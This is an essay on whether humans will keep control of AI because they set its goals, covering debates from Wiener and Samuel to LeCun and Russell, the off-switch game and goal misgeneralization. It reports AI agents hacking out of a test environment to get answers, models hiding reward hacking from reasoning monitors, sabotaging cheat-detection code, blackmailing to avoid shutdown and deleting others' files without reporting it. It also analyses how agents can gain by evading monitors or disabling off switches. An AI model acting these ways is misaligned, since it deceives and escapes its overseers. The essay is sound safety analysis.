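# The claim that humans will stay in control of AI because we set its goals

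## The claim, who makes it and what it assumes

Many people who write about artificial intelligence, including researchers who helped invent it, hold that advanced AI will stay under human control because humans decide what it is for. The popular argument is that a machine has no desires of its own, and that people build it, give it its goals, and can overrule it or switch it off. On this view, the machine will serve human goals however capable it becomes. Proponents are responding to the worry that systems more capable than people could steer events against human wishes. The two sides were already debating this in the journal *Science* in 1960.

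*Control* means that people can see what an AI system is doing, can change or stop it, and get outcomes that follow what they want. Someone who can switch a system off but has no idea what it is doing has only partial control. An *objective* is what designers write down or reward: a formula, a training signal or an instruction. A *learned goal* is what a trained system actually pursues, which may differ from the objective. This is possible because developers of modern AI mostly choose an objective and use a training procedure to adjust billions of numbers inside the system until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Good scores in training don't establish that the system is pursuing the objective. A *human in the loop* is an arrangement in which a person must approve, or can veto, what an automated system does, as when a doctor signs off a machine's diagnosis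 before treatment starts.

"We set its goals" can mean that people write the training objective, which is plainly true, or that they determine the goal the AI learns, which needs evidence. Much of the popular argument's appeal comes from treating the two meanings as the same.

### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described the claim in order to reject it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he wrote that the "man in the street" believes nothing can come out of a machine "which has not been put into it". People conclude from this that a machine made by humans "must remain continually subject to man", and that humans can interfere or change policy at any time.

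Wiener's counterexample was checkers. The simplest game-playing machine scores each possible move by giving fixed weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then plays the move with the highest score. A learning machine also reviews past games, works out which weighting best matches the games it won, and plays on with the new weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such machines could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them. The programmer had supplied the factors and the method for adjusting their weights, but not the strategy. Wiener concluded that these machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. He allowed that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but he feared that with a fast machine this understanding would come late.

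Wiener also compared machines to slaves, an analogy that has held up less well. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient, but he argued that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." A clever Greek slave, he thought, must often have controlled his less intelligent Roman master. The slave, though, had wishes of his own before anyone gave him an order, and defenders of the claim deny that machines do. The analogy therefore assumes what Wiener needed to prove.

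Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the abridged text in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, barring the odd malfunction, nothing comes out of it that nobody put in. A machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, either "as specified in advance" or as "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer". Samuel held that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and human action is as mechanical as the machine's.

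The two men agreed about what the checkers program did but disagreed about how reassuring the word "derived" should be. Samuel was right that every weight in his program came from a rule he had chosen. That does not mean he could foresee the weights or, in a less tidy setting than checkers, that he would like what they led to. Later writers call a derived aim like this an *instrumental goal*, which a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal, such as staying switched on in order to finish a task. Under Samuel's formula, such goals are allowed and count as the programmer's own.

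Two decades later, Samuel still held this view. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a commentary on a 1952 paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) attributed Wiener's later warnings to "an almost paranoid obsession" and called his fears "largely unjustified". In 1952 Wiener had been calm about computers, partly because he expected them always to be severely limited. Samuel pointed out that they had outgrown those limits and done a great deal of good anyway. That was a fair description of the world in 1981, but nearly all computers then ran instructions that people had written out, so their good record is little evidence about systems whose behaviour comes from training.

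### The modern defenders

The best-known defender today is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years Meta's chief AI scientist. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave the argument an evolutionary basis in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article in Scientific American. They argued that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct and, in some primates, a drive to dominate along with it. Intelligence is a separate adaptation that does not itself produce that drive. Because AI systems never went through natural selection, their "intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it". LeCun and Zador expected armies to turn AI into weapons and economies to suffer from it, but wrote that even in the worst case "the robots will remain under our command".

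LeCun later made the point more boldly in a social media post quoted in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*. He had "no doubt" that AI would one day exceed humans in every domain, but he still expected humans to remain the apex species, because the urge to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". He argued that the smartest person in a company is often not the boss, and wrote, "We will design AI to be like the supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member." This claim is much stronger than the common reassurance that AI is too stupid to be dangerous, because it is meant to hold even after AI surpasses people.

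The separation of intelligence from motive is sound, and many people who worry about AI accept it, but it also gives reason for concern. Intelligence that can serve any goal will serve a badly chosen one just as ably. A system with no survival instinct might also protect itself in order to complete its task. LeCun and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued over this possibility in 2019.

The psychologist Steven Pinker also separates intelligence from goals. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay from a 2019 collection, he writes that the goals "are extraneous to the intelligence" and that being smart "is not the same as wanting something". But he thinks AI stays under control mostly through ordinary engineering, in which developers build a technology in increments, test it before they release it, and keep adjusting it. He points to deaths in industrial,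 domestic and transport accidents, which have fallen by more than 95 percent from their peaks as governments and engineers learned from the statistics. He also argues that a machine that tried to seize power would need people to build its chips and supply its electricity. He answers "Don't build one" to the threat of an all-powerful computer that nobody can tamper with.

Pinker cannot use Samuel's dilemma because he holds that purpose, in both brains and machines, is a physical process that acts to close the gap between the current state of the world and a goal state. On that view, a machine can have goals in the full sense without magic, so the question for the modern case is which goals it has and who can change them.

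Milton Mueller, a scholar of technology policy, made a more institutional case in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in 2025. He argues that AI does not act autonomously because someone always directs it or trains it toward a goal, even if only by typing a prompt. When a system seems to disregard its instructions, he blames the instructions. His example, as Georgia Tech summarises the paper, is a program playing a boat-racing video game that scored more points by circling the course than it would have by winning the race. Mueller attributes this to a glitch in the reward, not to a will in the machine, and adds that "computer scientists can reprogram it to fix the problem". He also argues that an AI system would need robots, power and infrastructure to get beyond human reach, and that different laws govern different uses of AI, such as copyright for scraped data and drug regulation for medicine.

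Mueller is right that the boat did what it was rewarded for doing. But somebody had set that goal, and the boat still did not race. The example supports his view only together with his remark about reprogramming, which assumes that someone notices the fault in time and that the system can still be corrected, both of which are easy in a video game.

### LeCun's objective-driven design

LeCun's technical proposal concerns a different kind of machine from today's chatbots, although his version of the claim is often quoted as if it covered them. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is the extra training that developers give a finished model to improve how it behaves.

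The proposed system works by planning. A perception module turns what the system senses into an abstract description of the world, the starting state. A world model then predicts, for any sequence of actions the system might take, the states that would follow. Two kinds of objective score the prediction. The task objective measures how far the final state is from the goal. The guardrail objectives, which LeCun calls "immutable", put a cost on unsafe states anywhere along the way. If T is the task cost, G the guardrail cost and s₁ to sₙ the predicted states, the system searches for the actions that make

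T(sₙ) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ)

as small as possible, and only then acts. Engineers already use this method, under the name of model predictive control. For long tasks LeCun stacks the planners. In his example of a trip from New York University to Paris, the top level settles on getting to the airport, which becomes the task for the level below, which settles on going down to the street and taking a taxi. Guardrails apply at every level.

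The guardrails address a danger that LeCun concedes. He discussed HAL, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, and granted that a machine with an objective and no constraints "will do stupid things", or damaging ones, to achieve it.

If such a system existed, "we set its goals" would be much closer to literally true than it is for a language model, because the objective would be a component that the machine uses to evaluate every act beforehand. Its safety would still depend on people writing the guardrails and weighting them heavily enough. Otherwise, a planner that minimises a sum will violate a guardrail to some degree if the gain on the task is big enough. The planner also scores predicted states, so the guardrails won't block a harmful plan if the world model fails to predict the harm.

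In the lecture, LeCun said of language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, "They are not controllable." He argued that if each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of one percent, that gives about 37 percent for a hundred tokens and almost nothing for a thousand. The formula assumes that errors are independent and can't be corrected, so it poorly describes models that check and revise their own work. Still, it shows how little he then trusted fine-tuning. He also listed controllable and safe systems among the things that AI still lacked, and in 2024 he presented the design as a research programme.

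LeCun's recent remarks are less rigorous. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun, by then chairman of his own company, AMI Labs, called an AI takeover science fiction. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. The first argument stops holding as AI becomes more capable. The second relies on fine-tuning, the method his objective-driven design was supposed to replace. Neither argument can draw on whatever safety that design would provide.

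### Should, can and will

Many statements from 2026 resemble the claim but say that humans should stay in control, not that they will. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants superintelligence to remain "under human control" (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). OpenAI wrote in *built for broad benefit* that powerful systems must stay "subject to human control". Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (quoted in CP24, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' to AI*).

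These statements say that humans *should* stay in control. Hardly anyone disagrees, but that is not evidence about what will happen. Some of the people who say it think control could fail. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September that "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Sunil 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). In November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

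The claim that humans *can* stay in control is about ability. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026) covered an argument among AI executives about this claim. Altman treated control as a choice and said people should not willingly hand over decisions about humanity's direction. Wang doubted that people would keep that choice, because systems that build their own successors without human help might advance beyond anyone's ability to steer them. LeCun's design is a proposal for how people could keep control, if engineers manage to build it.

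The claim that humans *will* stay in control assumes both that they can and that they will keep choosing to when handing over control looks attractive. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. Yet CP24 also reports that he said in February that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over". The two statements need not contradict each other, since Amodei separates bounded jobs such as driving from decisions about how to govern a society. But his February remark shows how a sensible person might deliberately give up control of something important.

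LeCun and Zador give an argument for their *will* statement about robots under our command. President Trump made a *will* statement without an argument when he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. That would be a form of human oversight by one person, but he did not explain how a president would see what a system was doing or stop it.

### Four assumptions

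To get from "people set the goals" to "people will stay in control", the argument needs the following.

1. People can state the goal they want.
2. A trained system takes on that goal.
3. A person in the process can catch and stop errors.
4. Control of each system adds up to control of society.

The claim can still hold despite some of the failures on this list. If people reliably catch errors, designers can state a goal badly, watch what happens and try again, which is roughly how Pinker and Mueller expect things to go. This is the strongest version of the claim because it doesn't require anyone to get the objective right the first time. But it depends mostly on human correction, and the failures may not be independent. A system that has learned some other goal could have reason to hide its errors or avoid being shut down, and correction would then be hardest when the other safeguards had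 failed.

LeCun's design tries to remove the doubt about whether training instils the right goal by building the objective into the machine, though training would still shape the world model that the planner relies on. But the design depends much more on whether people can write down what they want, including the guardrails.

Defenders of the claim have argued least for the step from controlling single AI systems to humans staying in control of society. Pinker and Mueller discuss institutions, and both trust that laws and norms will keep restraining technology as they have before. LeCun and Zador list lost jobs and rising inequality as risks but treat them as separate from control, though the two can be connected. Even if every AI system in a country did just what its owner asked, most people there could lose their say over the country's future if the firms and governments that own the systems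 stopped needing their work or consent.

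## Whether people can state the goal they want

The best-known case that people can't state the goal they want an AI to pursue is *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. His article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, adapted from the book, describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. Russell thinks people can't specify such an objective completely and correctly, and that the resulting harm grows with the machine's abilities.

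A *misspecified objective* leaves out or misstates part of what its designers want. It does damage because the machine compares plans only by how they score on the objective. The machine will therefore choose a plan that gains a little on something the objective counts, even if that plan ruins something it doesn't count. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. In Ovid's version, the god lets Midas wash the gift away in a river. Much of the argument since 2019 has been about whether AI designers would also get a chance to correct their mistake.

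The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert society to achieve its goals would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell answered that it might well understand, but the trouble would not count against the plan unless the objective penalized it. Brooks's point is stronger now than when he made it, because language models trained on human writing can usually state what a request leaves unsaid. Designers may no longer need to list every value by hand, but they still need that understanding to govern what the system does.

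### Fetching the coffee

Russell's standard example is a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of the person switching the robot off first is 0.01, leaving the person alone yields 0.99 on average. Disabling the person yields 1, so the robot presses the button to gain the extra 0.01.

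This robot needs to stay on only because it can't deliver coffee when it is off. Nobody gave it the goal of surviving, so self-preservation is an instrumental goal, or in Samuel's terms a "derived" intention.

The obvious fix is to penalize the robot for disabling people. With a penalty of p, pressing the button yields 1 − p, so leaving the person alone is better whenever p is above 0.01. But if the robot can also lock the kitchen door so that nobody reaches the switch, doing so still yields 1, because the penalty covers only disabling people. The designer can add a penalty for locking the door, and for each further route, but only if someone thinks of it.

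The size of the penalty is also hard to set. If the task were worth 1,000, removing the same 1 percent risk would gain the robot 10, so a penalty of 0.05 would not deter it. An enormous penalty works for a precisely described act, such as pressing a particular button. But if it applied to something as broad as "interfering with people", the slightest chance of interference would outweigh the value of the coffee, and the robot would never move.

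### The 2019 debate

Russell raised the example in a public Facebook thread about LeCun and Zador's *Scientific American* article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. Russell called the point "a simple mathematical observation". LeCun did not dispute the mathematics, but he thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where engineers could build a superintelligent machine yet were foolish enough to give it such an objective without safeguards. He said people could also build cars without brakes, but would have no reason to.

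LeCun also replied that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. This is less true of an open-ended job, such as the example another participant, Elliot Olds, had already given of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. LeCun added that any machine is vulnerable to physical attack, however clever it is, just as a virus can kill a person. He also said people could build a second machine solely to neutralise the first. He expected the second machine to win every time, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. One generalisation is weak support for that prediction, and the defending machine would need a well-specified objective of its own.

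LeCun's most important reply was that designers would be able to add new terms to the objective when unforeseen behaviour appeared. He expected machines to be much easier to control than people because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while society can influence people and companies only from outside, through education and law.

Zador questioned whether disabling the human would be optimal, since people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. The coffee example supports him. If attacking the person carries a 2 percent chance that somebody stops the robot, the attack yields 0.98, which is worse than doing nothing. But Zador added that an all-powerful robot could protect itself in many other ways, such as putting a forcefield around the off switch. Russell said he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off. Zador gave a good reason to expect less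 violence from such machines than films suggest, but the forcefield would still end human control, even though it hurts nobody.

LeCun then gave an example of people correcting an objective. Facebook, where he ran AI research, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this "makes my point for me", because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that was not especially intelligent but reached billions of people for hours a day. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since people had dealt with the bad side effects when they emerged.

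Both descriptions are accurate. Facebook did replace the objective, after the system had been running on an enormous scale. The ranking system had no means of opposing the change. So the episode is decent evidence that companies revise bad objectives, but we can learn little from it about a system that could anticipate the revision.

By the end, LeCun had proposed as common ground that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought the remaining dispute was over the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that people could no longer change.

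Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, summarised the exchange similarly. He thought the disagreement was about whether people can handle misaligned values, which he considered possible but not certain. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were perhaps satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell was not, given the stakes. Bengio later worried that as agents become more powerful, they exploit gaps in their objectives more easily and each gap does more damage, which leaves people less time to react.

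### Noticing faults and fixing them

Milton Mueller makes the case for correction by comparing an AI system's objective to a law or a contract. No drafter foresees every situation. People find loopholes, others notice the results, and legislatures and courts revise the text. On this view, a misspecified objective is an ordinary nuisance of a kind societies have managed for centuries.

The comparison is a good one, and researchers on the other side use it too. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, likens the designer's difficulty to what economists call incomplete contracting, where the parties cannot settle in advance what should happen in every case. But laws have a mixed record. In the Facebook thread, LeCun conceded that the correction of corporations and governments "occasionally fails". Russell gave the example of fossil-fuel companies,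 which he said anticipated global warming decades ago and campaigned successfully against the remedy. He also noted that regulators can measure and tax pollution, but that the harm done by a system that manipulates what people want is very hard to quantify.

Feedback can therefore correct a fault only if somebody sees it, and training can make faults harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, the working it sets down before it answers. Taking a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, means scoring well without doing the task as intended. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

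According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the answers that go with reward hacking became 26 percent more common over the run, so the model was apparently cheating more while writing about it less. The passage also describes a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the first one.

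A developer who judged progress only by the written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. But Google found the fault, published it and cited it as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. The run was also small, and no released model came out of it. Mueller and LeCun can fairly count this as a case of feedback working. Google caught the fault because it could also inspect the answers, which gave it a second measure of cheating. People may have no such check on tasks where they can't easily judge the answer.

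Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives behind this kind of failure. An agent earns reward for completing its mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still increases its reward on average, training favours treating the rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what people intended. In the coffee robot example, a penalty of 0.05 is enough to protect the person if it always applies. If the monitor catches only one violation in ten, the expected penalty is 0.005, and the robot again gains more reward by disabling the person. Better monitoring raises the expected penalty, but Baum warns that further training can also make an agent better at evading the monitor.

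When LeCun argued with Russell in 2019, he could say that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Companies now use agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, and some of these agents' failures look much like the coffee example. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test so that they could get a good score.

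There is also encouraging evidence. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI models cheat, running each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeating each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives one example of what counted as cheating. An agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Its instructions hadn't mentioned other people's files. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. InternetUA reports 4.1 percent each for two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

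Those low rates are evidence against the idea that an incomplete instruction must end badly. Some developers have evidently built systems that fill in most of what a request leaves out, at least in the situations Gray Swan tested. The differences between companies suggest that this takes deliberate work, and a developer can sell a model without doing it.

### A machine that is unsure of its objective

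Russell proposes that we stop giving machines a fixed objective. A machine should instead aim at what people want, remain uncertain about what that is, and treat their behaviour as evidence of it. Someone reaching for the off switch, for example, is a sign that the machine has misjudged what they want.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the idea into a simple game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the human. It moves first and can act without asking the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's score is the outcome's value to the human.

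Suppose the robot's action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. A faultless human would allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring to the human yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average. The robot does better by leaving the off switch alone, just as a person does better with free, reliable advice before a decision.

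Real people make mistakes. If the human errs with probability e in either direction, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring then yields

8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e,

which beats 4 only when e is below one third. Someone who is wrong a quarter of the time is still worth consulting, at 5 against 4. Someone who tosses a coin is not, at 2. The paper's own example of a bad overseer is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, to whom nobody would want the car to offer a big red off switch. With a machine more capable than its owners, though, an adult's objections might start to look like the toddler's.

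The paper also gives a general result. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and E[π′] measures how strongly that probability rises, on average, with the action's true value. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Δ is higher when the robot is less certain of the action's value and when the human is better at telling good actions from bad ones. A robot that is confident in its best guess but expects the human to overrule it has reason to disable the switch.

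Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most valuable when it is as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Extra uncertainty reduces its value more when it has many actions to choose from, which is a problem for general-purpose systems. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) keeps the basic result under somewhat more realistic assumptions, in which the human first communicates a preference and may reason imperfectly. The robot still leaves the off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

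The main objection is that the robot's uncertainty doesn't last. Suppose the robot learns more and comes to believe that its action is good with probability 0.99. Acting at once now yields 9.7 and deferring yields 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the human's error rate, so deferring is better only if e is below about 2 percent. If the robot is certain that its action is good, any chance of human error makes acting at once the better choice.

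A robot that foresees this could also disable the switch now, find out for itself whether the action is good, and go ahead only if it is. Before subtracting any value lost by investigating, this also yields 8 in the original example, the same as deferring to a faultless human and 12e more than deferring to a real one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their game leaves out this option, since the human is the robot's only source of information.

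*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains why this worries the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organisation associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky. If the machine learned exactly what people want, its refusal to stop might do little harm, although people would have lost control in the sense of being able to stop it. The danger is that the machine becomes certain of a mistaken objective. Somebody has to write the rule by which it infers what people want from their behaviour, and people procrastinate, change their minds and act against their own interests. If the rule misinterprets this behaviour, the machine can settle on the wrong objective and no longer treat protests as evidence of what people want. People who can't state their goal therefore still face the difficulty of stating how a machine should learn it.

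Russell replied that this is still progress. Nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but a programmer can write a method for calculating it and prove that the method is correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves. But he argued that this doesn't help with shutdown, because a machine with a flawed rule would still prefer to extract what it needs from people and carry on.

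Russell also maintained that the machine would let people switch it off, since it starts from weak assumptions and approaches certainty only gradually. That answer is strongest while people know things the machine can't easily discover. The 2016 paper notes that even a machine that knew people's preferences exactly might lack some fact that made its plan disastrous. This gives the machine a reason to listen to people, but it could do that with the switch disconnected. The machine will keep the switch working only if it expects human judgement to be better than its own even after it has heard what people have to say.

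Another obstacle is practical. The 2022 post points out that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, has no natural place for uncertainty about what people want. LeCun's proposed planner has an obvious place for it because its objective is explicit. Russell responded that other kinds of AI allow for this uncertainty and that future systems might combine them with deep learning.

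## Whether a trained system takes on the goal it was given

Even if designers wrote down exactly what they wanted, the system they trained could pursue something else. *Inner misalignment* is a mismatch between the objective used in training and the goal the system learned. It differs from a misspecified objective, where designers wrote down the wrong thing.

Training scores only a system's behaviour, so the system can take on a goal its designers didn't intend. If two goals would produce the same behaviour in every training situation, they get the same score, even if the designers intended only one of them. Which goal the system takes on then depends on other things, such as which is easier for the network to learn.

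Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the first full statement of the problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). In one example, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and it gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Rewarding it for reaching anything red would have given the same rewards in training. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the agent might head for either, and we can't predict which from its perfect training record.

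Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned about a network that searches through possible plans and picks those that score well by some internal standard. LeCun's proposed planner would do this by design, using a standard written by engineers. Hubinger and colleagues asked what happens when training produces both the planner and its standard without anyone designing them. They separated *outer alignment*, the match between the written objective and what designers intend, from *inner alignment*, the match between the network's own standard and the written objective. The claim that "we set its goals" is true of such a system only if both hold. They thought developers might be able to avoid creating such networks, but that the conditions that produce them were "very poorly understood".

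Like LeCun and Zador, who used evolution that same year to reassure people, Hubinger and colleagues also used it as an illustration. They pointed out that selection favoured whatever left more descendants, yet it produced people who care little about the frequency of their genes and sometimes decide not to have children. Training is a selection process too, so it might also produce goals it was not selecting for. They called this no more than an evocative analogy and did not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Finding out whether machine learning behaves this way took experiments.

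### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the first demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. The agent earned a reward only for collecting the coin, so the objective was correct. But in all 100,000 training levels the coin was at the right-hand end, so the reward was the same whether the agent learned to get the coin or to go to the end.

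The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. This failure is worrying because an agent that stays competent in unfamiliar surroundings can use its full ability to pursue the wrong goal, whereas one that loses its competence causes accidents.

An agent that always runs right will hit some coins by accident, so not every coin it gets counts as a success. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, retrained the agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, while a crude program that chose at random among rightward moves got it in 55.50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues thought the trained agent's small lead probably came from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent ran past the coin and then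 jumped against the end wall forever.

Even "go to the end" was an imperfect description of what the agent had learned. Its training used an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high estimates near the end wall whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the wall passable, the actor kept moving right, through the wall, in all 114 cases where it got that far, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, but neither had learned that the coin was the goal.

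When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels, the agents went after it far more reliably, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that scattering the coin over the last fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. A maze task required more variation. The agent learned to run to the top right corner, where a piece of cheese always lay, and it kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

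These results give solid support to the view that humans will stay in control, because they show that a little variety in training can correct a learned goal. But the researchers knew what to vary because they had held it constant themselves, and nobody has a list of everything that stays constant when a language model is trained.

### What language models carry over

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then use examples and rewards to make it behave like a helpful assistant. That later training covers a tiny share of the situations the model will encounter, so its behaviour in the rest depends on how it generalises from that training.

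Training can teach a model more than its developers intended. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was rewarded. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Safety training in ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

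When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. The model was rewarded for the same cheating in both cases but learned different behaviour from it, so the reward alone does not determine what a system learns.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how good behaviour carries over to new situations. Some of Anthropic's earlier models had chosen blackmail in fictional scenarios where an engineer was about to shut them down. The researchers concluded that safety training had not covered this kind of situation, because it consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the scenarios had the model working with email and other tools. They think the model responded to the unfamiliar situation by falling back on patterns from the text it was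 first trained on, which included a good deal of science fiction about badly behaved AI.

Researchers tried several ways to make Claude Sonnet 4 misbehave less, and tested it in three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. It initially misbehaved 22 percent of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also contained good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 percent.

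The researchers got a more informative result when they trained the model on a task very unlike the test, advising people who faced their own ethical dilemmas. This training matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

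Training directly on imitations of the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained partly this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the scenarios, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. As with Google's misapplied penalty, the training reduced a sign of the problem but left most of the problem in place.

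Other experiments show the CoinRun ambiguity in language models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave identical training in good conduct to models that had read different documents about how they were supposed to behave. The models could end up with different values. Developers can use such documents to influence how a model interprets its training examples, but the result also means that the examples alone are consistent with more than one set of values.

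Researchers disagree about how long such an influence lasts. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs, which cut one model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In related experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents survived further training by reward. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of a different set of documents tended to disappear once the model was trained to reason. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether those documents showed AI behaving well or badly. The further training in Anthropic's experiments rewarded harmless behaviour, which may partly explain why the results differ.

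Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers clearly have a strong influence on what a model learns, but the claim that "we set its goals" suggests they can also reliably predict how broadly it will apply what it learns, which they can't yet do.

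### What a clean test can establish

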